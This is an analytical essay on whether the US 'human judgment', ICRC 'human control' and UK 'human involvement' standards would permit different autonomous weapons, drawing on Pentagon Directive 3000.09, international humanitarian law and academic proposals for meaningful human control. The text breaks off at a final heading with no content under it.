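# Whether "human judgment", "human control" and "human involvement" permit different autonomous weapons

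## Autonomous weapons, the three standards and the question

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and strikes a target without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Newer ones can look for a wider range of targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an armed drone that can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets even where jamming has cut off its operator.

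Governments broadly agree that people must keep a role in the use of these weapons, but they use different terms for it. The "human judgment" standard, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The "human control" standard, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states favour, would require people to control the weapon or its effects. The "human involvement" standard, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

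The question is whether the choice of words decides which weapons an army may have. If it does, at least one weapon should pass one standard and fail another. The alternative is that all three standards allow the same weapons and differ only over what an army may target, for how long, over what area and under what supervision.

### Where people act in an attack

Identifying a target means classifying something the sensors have picked up, for instance recognizing a hot, box-shaped object as a tank. Selecting it means choosing it from everything in view as the object to hit. Engaging it means using force against it. An autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings (heat, shape, a radar signal) that triggers a strike.

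The person who launches the weapon therefore need not know which object it will hit. This is central to the ICRC's objection in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), which warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses the same distinction to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has picked out an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count. So a drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after six tanks seen at a bridge, but autonomous if the operator sends it after any tank in the valley.

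Suppose an army wants to stop an armoured column with a drone of this kind, which hunts tanks by their heat and shape. People began shaping the strike years earlier, when engineers chose the sensors, decided whether the drone would carry a radio link, and settled what it does when it finds nothing. Testers then tried it out. The Pentagon requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their tactics to fool the weapon, and more tests if later changes to the system or its surroundings call for them. It also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service, unless an exception applies.

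The remaining decisions are part of the operation. Someone sets the target profile, and a loose one will match more enemy vehicles but also more civilian ones, such as tractors. A commander chooses where and when the drone will operate, for example in one valley for thirty minutes because reconnaissance has shown no civilians there. An operator then activates the drone. If the drone is autonomous, no one has to do anything more, though an operator with a radio link may keep watching and call it back. Some weapons also stop by themselves. Under the Pentagon's rules, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or get further input from an operator.

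These stages depend on one another. If the engineers left out the radio link, nobody can supervise or recall the drone later. A choice at one stage can also make up for a weakness at another, so a crude sensor matters less if the commander sends the drone to an empty valley. Much of the disagreement over human judgment, control and involvement is about how much of this compensation to allow, and in particular whether careful choices before launch can replace a person who watches the strike.

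### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand describes people by their place in a "loop" of decisions. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the target. A person is on the loop if the weapon strikes by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security roughly equates the first two labels with the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

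The labels are handy but too coarse for comparing the standards, partly because they describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2, says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously there, which STM disputes. A rule against "out of the loop" weapons would have to specify whether it forbids the drone or only one of its settings.

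The labels also cover only the last part of the attack. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts two forms of human involvement: live supervision, and control through limits that people set on a system beforehand. The loop labels describe only live supervision. A drone that searches a single field for two minutes and one that searches a province for a day are both "out of the loop" if nobody can recall them, though the commander of the first has a far better idea of what it will hit.

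Even a person in the loop may have little control. The British policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react. An operator with an abort switch is on the loop, but may be able to stop only the next shot. Advance approval can also become outdated. Just Security describes a commander who approves a drone attack on a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the drones selected those targets, and the Pentagon's definitions do not settle it.

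### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs all weapons, including autonomous ones, and will do so whatever governments decide about new standards. Its duties fall on people and states, not machines. Three of its rules matter most here.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify their targets and limit civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

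Distinction is easier to build into a machine than proportionality. A target profile can partly distinguish military targets from civilian objects, because a tank has a recognisable shape and few civilians own one. Proportionality depends on who is near the tank and how much military advantage destroying it would bring that day. Somebody has to make that assessment, and with an autonomous weapon they usually have to make it before launch and rely on it still being correct at the time of the strike.

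Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also obliges its parties to review each new weapon before adopting it and determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain carries out these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require a legal review of autonomous weapons, with a preliminary review before formal development for those that need senior approval. These reviews cover the weapon and its expected uses, not particular strikes, so the commander still has to apply the three rules to each strike.

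### Barred outright or restricted in use

The comparison depends on the distinction made by the words "some or all" in Article 36. A standard bars a weapon outright if it permits no use of it. It restricts a weapon's use if it permits the weapon only against certain targets, in certain places, for a limited time or under supervision.

The law does not ban the tank-hunting drone, but it restricts where and how people may use it. Over open desert, with no civilians for many kilometres, an object with the heat and shape of a tank is almost certainly a tank, and a commander can lawfully release the drone there. Over a town, the same sensors pick up buses, generators and fire engines, and some of these may match the profile closely enough to trigger a strike. Better sensors would reduce that risk, but they would not remove the danger to civilians near a real tank. A tank parked against a block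 of flats is a military objective, but the deaths in the flats may be excessive, and a drone that matches only heat and shape takes no account of them. If nobody has assessed that danger before launch and nobody is watching, releasing the drone over the town is unlawful.

The ICRC wants to prohibit outright any autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a drone that hunts soldiers would have no permitted use, even in a desert that held only soldiers. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted both outright prohibitions and rules that depend on the circumstances. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to forbid "in all circumstances" any such weapon that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. A separate clause forbids use where people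 cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires in the circumstances. That clause would forbid using the drone over the town but not in the desert. The Pentagon presents its own policy as prohibiting no type of weapon. When it reissued the directive in January 2023, Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

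A restriction on use can effectively ban some designs by leaving them with no permitted use. If a standard required live supervision of every strike, a weapon without a radio link could never meet it. A limit of one hour and one square kilometre would rule out a drone designed only to search a coastline for a day. Finding out what a standard bars therefore requires applying it to particular machines, not just looking for the word "prohibited".

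Three kinds of weapon serve as test cases. Sensor-fused submunitions are small munitions that a shell or bomb releases over an area. Each one scans the ground beneath it and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile. Loitering munitions are drones with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into the target. Automated air defence systems detect incoming missiles, shells or aircraft and can shoot them down without waiting for a person's order.

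### What "permit" means under each standard

The American and British standards are national policy, so each government can rewrite its own. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic observed in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the 2023 American directive covers only the Department of Defense and leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. In June 2026 the White House gave the Secretary of War, its title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update to the directive (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That month the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the policy's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

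"Human control" is mostly a proposal for new international law. The ICRC accepts that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons, but argues that it leaves some questions unanswered and that states need a new treaty. It hoped that states would open negotiations in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate them, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

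The American standard permits a weapon if the Pentagon's own rules let its officials develop and field it, and the British standard works the same way for the Ministry of Defence. Saying that the human control standard permits a weapon is a prediction about what a treaty would allow if states adopted one, and the answer depends on whose draft they chose. IHL applies in all three cases, so a weapon can meet the Pentagon's rules and still be unlawful to use in a given town. Failing the ICRC's test does not by itself make a weapon unlawful today.

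## "Human judgment": the United States standard

The phrase "human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the internal order that sets Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, described the rewrite as the first major update (Scharre 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). It expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through reviews, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it set no major new limits on what the Pentagon could develop.

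### Status in December 2026

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

It is also hard to predict which way a revision would go. Under the memorandum, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A week after it appeared, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit them if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

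Congress has mostly regulated the directive by requiring notices and reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the law as of March 2026 required the defence secretary to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and of any waiver issued under it. The secretary also had to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States had approved and deployed. These provisions did not make the judgment requirement itself law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would, but Congress had apparently not settled the bill by October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to add AI safeguards to it. There is no confirmation that the provision had become law by early December.

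### Who must judge, over what, and when

The directive's central rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must "allow" the people who command and operate them to apply an appropriate degree of judgment to the use of force.

The standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgment. An operator is anyone who operates the weapon or the platform that carries it. Engineers and testers also influence a strike, but on a plain reading their choices cannot replace a commander's.

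The standard concerns human judgment over "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of each target. The Congressional Research Service interprets this judgment as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A commander who decides to send a tank-hunting drone into a particular valley for half an hour exercises judgment over the use of force, even though the drone will pick the tank.

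The rule does not specify when the judgment must happen. The closest guidance is in the checks before development, when officials must verify that the design allows enough judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Judgment during planning therefore counts, and a commander may exercise all of it before launch.

The verb "allow" also matters, because it makes this a rule about design. A weapon can meet it even if the person using it exercises no judgment. Separate rules require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. That wording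 would make the Pentagon responsible for whether people actually exercise judgment, as well as whether the weapon allows them to.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), unarmed platforms or cyber weapons.

### Limits on time and area, and testing

The directive's most concrete rule keeps each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. In the valley example, the drone must give up the search or contact its operator if it has found no tank after thirty minutes. The same applies if jamming cuts off its satellite navigation and it can no longer determine whether it is still over the valley. Because the rule allows either response, a drone without a radio link can comply by ending the attack itself.

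The time and area rule sets no maximum duration or area. It requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intended, so a drone that searches a whole province for two days complies if the commander intended it to. International humanitarian law may still forbid the mission.

The testing rules are similar. The US Department of Defense requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour, and calls for weapons "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". It defines failure broadly, to include human error, software bugs, decoys, jamming and surprises on the battlefield. But the directive explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never firing. It gives no number for an acceptable level.

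If later changes put the system into a new "operating state", testers must examine how it behaves in that state. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a possible cause. A drone that retrained its own target recognition during a campaign would therefore need new tests. Before a weapon that needs senior approval can enter service, testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

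Further rules require the controls to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules support human judgment more than their technical wording suggests, because operators need to see what the system is doing to exercise judgment over it.

### Senior review and its exemptions

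Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, first before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

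Before development, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, can stay within limits on time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they look for test results, completed training and doctrine, a full legal review and a system for monitoring changes in how and where troops use the weapon. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially from what the officials approved. For example, an army would need another review before using a drone approved for hunting tanks in the desert to hunt trucks in a city.

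Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
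- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment.

The exemptions for defending bases and crewed or uncrewed platforms apply only if the weapon attacks nothing but equipment and a supervising operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Exempt weapons are exempt only from the senior review, so the judgment requirement, the testing rules and the ordinary legal review still apply.

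An autonomous weapon that attacks people with lethal force always needs senior approval, because none of the directive's exemptions cover it. The directive does not prohibit such weapons, whereas the ICRC would.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The underlying rules still apply, so the weapon must allow appropriate judgment and stay within its limits, but no senior official has to verify this first.

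How strictly officials apply the review is unknown, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual weapons, and there is no public example of a weapon that the review stopped. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. An official at a January 2023 briefing declined to say whether any had, as did a spokesperson asked by DefenseScoop (2023) that September. There is some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its internal rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that some weapons and other projects with AI did not closely follow the department's AI guidelines. That finding concerns AI guidelines in general, so it shows little about the judgment rule.

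### Semi-autonomous weapons and homing munitions

Semi-autonomous weapons avoid senior review, so the boundary of that class matters. A weapon belongs to the class if it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has selected, timing the shot and homing in at the end. The operator must keep "control", the directive's own word, over which targets to attack.

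The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles and munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. Suppose a crew fires such a missile at an enemy warship well beyond the horizon. The missile flies most of the way without detecting the ship. When its seeker (the sensor in its nose) switches on, it can detect whatever is within a patch of sea that the directive calls the "acquisition basket". The crew times and aims the launch so that the chosen warship will probably be the only target in that patch.

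The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires only that the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that nothing but the selected target is in the seeker's acquisition basket. If a ferry has meanwhile sailed into the basket, the missile may hit it, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. If the crew fired the same missile into a strait to hit any warship it found there, they would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

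A weapon's classification therefore depends on its intended use as much as on its hardware. Just Security points out that some weapons can already work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the Pentagon can change that rule much faster than it can change a weapon's design.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

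In an August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction submitted to the GGE, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context, according to the Congressional Research Service, which quotes the paper. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the operation and "even across different functions in a weapon system". For example, using software to steer a drone around a hill needs less human attention than deciding to attack.

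The Congressional Research Service distinguishes judgment from control. It reads the directive as requiring broader human involvement rather than manual control of the weapon. This involvement includes a person deciding that the planned use is careful and lawful.

Another American paper, from March 2018, gives a reason to prefer this. It argues that automated functions for identifying, tracking and engaging targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. If so, a rule requiring manual control could push commanders towards a less accurate weapon. The argument depends on the claim about accuracy, which will hold for some weapons and surroundings but not others.

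An operator can have direct control over every strike and still exercise almost no judgment. In an imagined case, software marks vehicles as hostile on a screen, and no strike happens until the operator presses a button. Several hours into a shift, the operator is pressing it within a second of every alert and has stopped looking at the pictures. Critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington, saying that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

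The directive handles this operator awkwardly. Because a person formally selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the screen shows too little, or allows too little time to look, the design breaches the judgment requirement. If the operator ignores an adequate screen, the design complies, and the only breach is the operator's failure to take appropriate care. So although the Pentagon's standard is about judgment, how much scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on who controls the choice of target.

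In the other case, a commander launches a drone that nobody can recall. The commander knows from tests how often it mistakes other vehicles for tanks, has seen recent reconnaissance showing no civilians in the valley, and sets the drone to stop after thirty minutes. This commander has made a considered decision about the use of force but has no control over the drone after launch. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but the gunners choose where it lands.

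The directive permits, in principle, a drone that its operators cannot override. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that operators can override but "is not limited to" them, so the drafters expected some that operators cannot override. The drone would need senior approval and would have to end its own attack on time.

Like any approval given in advance, the commander's judgment can become outdated. If a bus drives into the valley after ten minutes, the commander may learn of it but be unable to do anything. A short time limit makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

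American policy is also less settled on this point than the definition suggests. The Pentagon's principles for military AI, which the directive applies to weapons that use AI, call for an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone that shuts itself down might satisfy that. The June 2026 memorandum, with which the updated directive must be consistent, calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A drone that nobody can reach after launch fits that definition poorly. The American government has begun to ask for something like control in the AI it buys, although its weapons policy still uses the term "judgment".

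Human judgment does not guarantee a good result. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, and Ramos authorized fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had both control and judgment and was still mistaken. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still make the decision.

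### What would fail

The directive prohibits no category of weapon, but some designs could not meet it. A drone would fail if it could not stay within any limit on time or area, or if its behaviour was too erratic for training to teach commanders what it would do. An interface that required the operator's approval but hid what the operator was approving would also fail. A weapon that worked on the test range but attacked the wrong objects when an enemy used decoys would fail if the errors exceeded what officials found acceptable.

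Engineers can repair many of these faults with a timer, a better screen or more testing. If they cannot, the Pentagon's flowchart ends in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system", which bars that design within the department. The standard does not bar a weapon because of what it targets or because it lacks a radio link. A drone that hunts soldiers and cannot be called back would face a demanding review, but it could pass.

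### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Critics object that a requirement of "appropriate" judgment excludes very little, because officials can always describe the level they chose as appropriate. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The people who decide what is appropriate also belong to the institution seeking the weapon, and they decide in private.

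The reply is that any fixed minimum would suit some weapons and not others. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a volley of fast missiles. The same rule might be too weak for a street full of civilians, where an operator could quickly approve a shot while knowing little about who is standing beside the target. Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little for sensors to confuse.

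The reply explains convincingly why the level of human judgment should vary, but it does not show that the level should be able to fall to almost nothing. The directive's effective minimum comes from the rules that accompany the word "appropriate", which limit time and area and require testing and legal review. These rules have some value, but they mostly require a weapon to match its commander's intentions and keep risks within what officials find acceptable. They therefore do little to restrain a commander with reckless intentions or officials who accept too much risk, and the law of war has to provide that restraint.

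A standard can also be flexible and still have a minimum. The Senate draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but requires every covered system to have certain features, including supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Enacting the draft would answer much of the objection but weaken the American case for judgment. The commander's drone in the valley could end its own attack, but without a radio link nobody could supervise it or take manual control, so the draft, read strictly, would prohibit it.

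## "Human control": direct control and control over effects

Supporters of "human control" also disagree about the commander's drone in the valley, which nobody can recall after launch. Some mean direct control, which requires a person to approve, steer or be able to stop each attack while it happens. The drone does not meet this requirement. Others mean control over effects, which requires people to be able to anticipate and limit what the weapon will do in the circumstances of the attack. The drone could qualify under this definition because its commander knows what triggers it, has checked the valley for civilians and has set a limit of thirty minutes.

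In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want limits on military robots, asked for direct control, including "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" (quoted in Horowitz and Scharre, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, 2015). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts control over effects first. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). The ICRC also wants live supervision, as far as feasible.

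### "Meaningful human control"

The best-known version of the phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British non-profit. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining it, and Horowitz and Scharre trace it to a 2013 report on British policy. In that report, Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

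Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people reject machines that apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not have real control. It concluded that people need more control than this, and used the word "meaningful" to stand for however much more is needed.

The group conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. An earlier briefing by the group, quoted by Horowitz and Scharre, listed "human judgement" and "human involvement" among the terms for the same or similar concepts, so the people who coined the phrase do not seem to have thought the choice of noun mattered much.

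The full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", emphasises what people should control. An attack is a legal unit, and people must apply the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) to each one. The campaign group Article 36 infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new judgment and has some way to act on it.

An attack can include several strikes on several objects, so a commander could make one decision to have a drone destroy six tanks in a column. But an attack must also have limits in space and time. Otherwise, one decision could cover a swarm of drones destroying enemy armour across a province for a month. The group fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "an attack" in this way, until a single decision covers many strikes that nobody has assessed.

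It proposed four key elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which responds as expected, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and works in a way that its users can understand;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon (including which objects will match its target profile) and the surroundings, including any civilians there;
- timely human judgment and action, with the potential for timely intervention;
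- accountability, both for the commander and for those who make and maintain the weapon or supply the information.

Article 36 suggests that a weapon operating for a long period may need a way for a human to intervene, because information about the target area goes out of date, but it does not demand this in every case. A larger search area also reduces control, since the commander knows less about what is in it, although a wide area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. By this reasoning, the drone might not need a radio link for thirty minutes in the valley, but it probably would for two days. The group gave no figures for time or area, and acknowledged that its elements do not settle how much control is enough.

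### Whether control requires a way to stop the attack

ICRAC's 2014 statement was more demanding. Besides a way to halt the attack, it required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and enough time to deliberate about the target.

Horowitz and Scharre, who both have ties to the American directive, rejected this as unrealistic. They pointed out that armies have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition with these requirements would arguably outlaw whole classes of non-autonomous weapons.

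Horowitz and Scharre instead looked at how people control existing weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and computers show, and then leaves the missile to guide itself. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without anyone pressing a button for each target. They counted both as cases of meaningful human control, and contrasted them with a person who presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about the targets.

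From these cases they derived three components of meaningful control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, proper design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon's use. The three components do not include the ability to recall the weapon.

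The argument from history works well against a rule for all weapons, but less well against a rule for autonomous ones. The person throwing a rock and the pilot have already chosen what to hit, whereas the commander of the valley drone has chosen only a type of target and a place. The defensive systems are a closer comparison, since they also pick their own targets, but Horowitz and Scharre describe people supervising them in real time and able to turn them off. None of their examples is a weapon that picks its own target and that nobody can stop. Their survey therefore shows that control has not always required a way to stop the attack, but not that such a weapon would be under control.

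Their version of human control is also close to the American standard of human judgment. They explain what makes a weapon controllable by listing requirements from the US directive, including realistic tests, clear interfaces, time limits and training. A treaty that used their definition of "human control" would probably allow much the same weapons as the Pentagon's rules.

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two purposes a control requirement could serve. It might be a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law, or it might be an additional legal test, under which a weapon without meaningful control could be illegal even if people could use it in line with every existing rule. They ask what problem the additional test would solve. Its supporters answer that a weapon might malfunction and hit the wrong target without anyone being responsible, and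 that some decisions are moral ones that people ought to make even if a machine could make them lawfully. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) gives similar reasons, including the dignity of human life.

### Different levels of control for different weapons

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) abandoned the search for a single test, although both belonged to ICRAC. They argued that a strict test for every weapon would rule out rocket and missile defences that raise few ethical or legal problems. But they also thought the Dutch government's approach was too permissive, because it treats commanders' planning before launch as sufficient control. That may work for a fixed target that planners have already located, but it works badly for a weapon that searches for targets after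 launch. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives the example of a drone that circles in search of radar signals. While it circles, the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital.

They want human control to serve three purposes. A person should be able to catch errors before they harm civilians. Someone should be answerable under criminal law if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. And a person, as a moral agent, should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. To apply these aims to particular weapons, they adapted a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

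| Level | What the software and the person do | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | For targets that people have located in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
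| 4 | Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation | Never |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception to levels 1 and 2. Only levels 4 and 5 describe autonomous weapons, so the proposal would allow such weapons for little except supervised defence. The valley drone would be at level 5, so the proposal would not allow it. A radio link would move it to level 4, but it would be hunting tanks, not defending an occupied site, and under the proposal loitering is a reason for more human control.

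The proposal's strict default is based mainly on uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. That uncertainty justifies caution over a busy road, where a mistake could kill civilians. It is a weaker reason in a valley that people have confirmed is empty of civilians, where the proposal would still require someone to approve each strike on a tank. Requiring approval there has to be justified mostly by accountability and the idea that a person should make the decision, and those reasons apply wherever the weapon is.

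They also don't think that supervision always amounts to control. Operators tend to trust a machine too much when their only task is to override it, and very fast weapons may leave them no time to intervene. Level 4 can then become level 5 in practice.

### What the ICRC requires

The ICRC (2021) proposed limits on the autonomous weapons that it would not ban. These limits covered the types of target, where people may use the weapons, and the duration, area and scale of their use. The limits on duration, area and scale were meant to allow human judgment and control over a specific attack. The ICRC also called for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

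The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published as a position paper in October 2025, argues that because the user does not choose the exact target, the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make before the weapon is activated. The assessment must cover the whole search area and the whole time the weapon is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, each time the weapon selects and strikes an object is a separate attack, which began when someone activated the weapon. A commander who releases a drone that can destroy six tanks must be satisfied beforehand that all six strikes would be lawful.

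Nobody can control a weapon's effects if too many outcomes are possible, so the ICRC wants strict limits on time, area and the number of strikes. It would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. Under these limits, a drone could find and attack tanks in an empty valley but not in a town, even with an operator watching.

The user must also be able to "understand, predict and explain" how the weapon works and what it will do, with reasonable certainty. This includes knowing how its sensors respond to darkness, bad weather and decoys. The ICRC doubts that weapons that continue to learn after activation could meet this requirement, and has similar doubts about some swarms.

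The position paper is more flexible, requiring effective supervision and timely deactivation only "to the maximum extent feasible". If these are not feasible, the weapon must have an effective way to destroy or disable itself. The valley drone might qualify if it reliably disabled itself after thirty minutes.

A lot then depends on what counts as "feasible". The ICRC reads the rule on precautions to mean that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. This suggests that an army whose drones had no radio would have a weak case for claiming that supervision was not feasible if it could have sent drones with a working radio link. Its case would be stronger if enemy jamming would have cut off any link.

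### Two rules about targets

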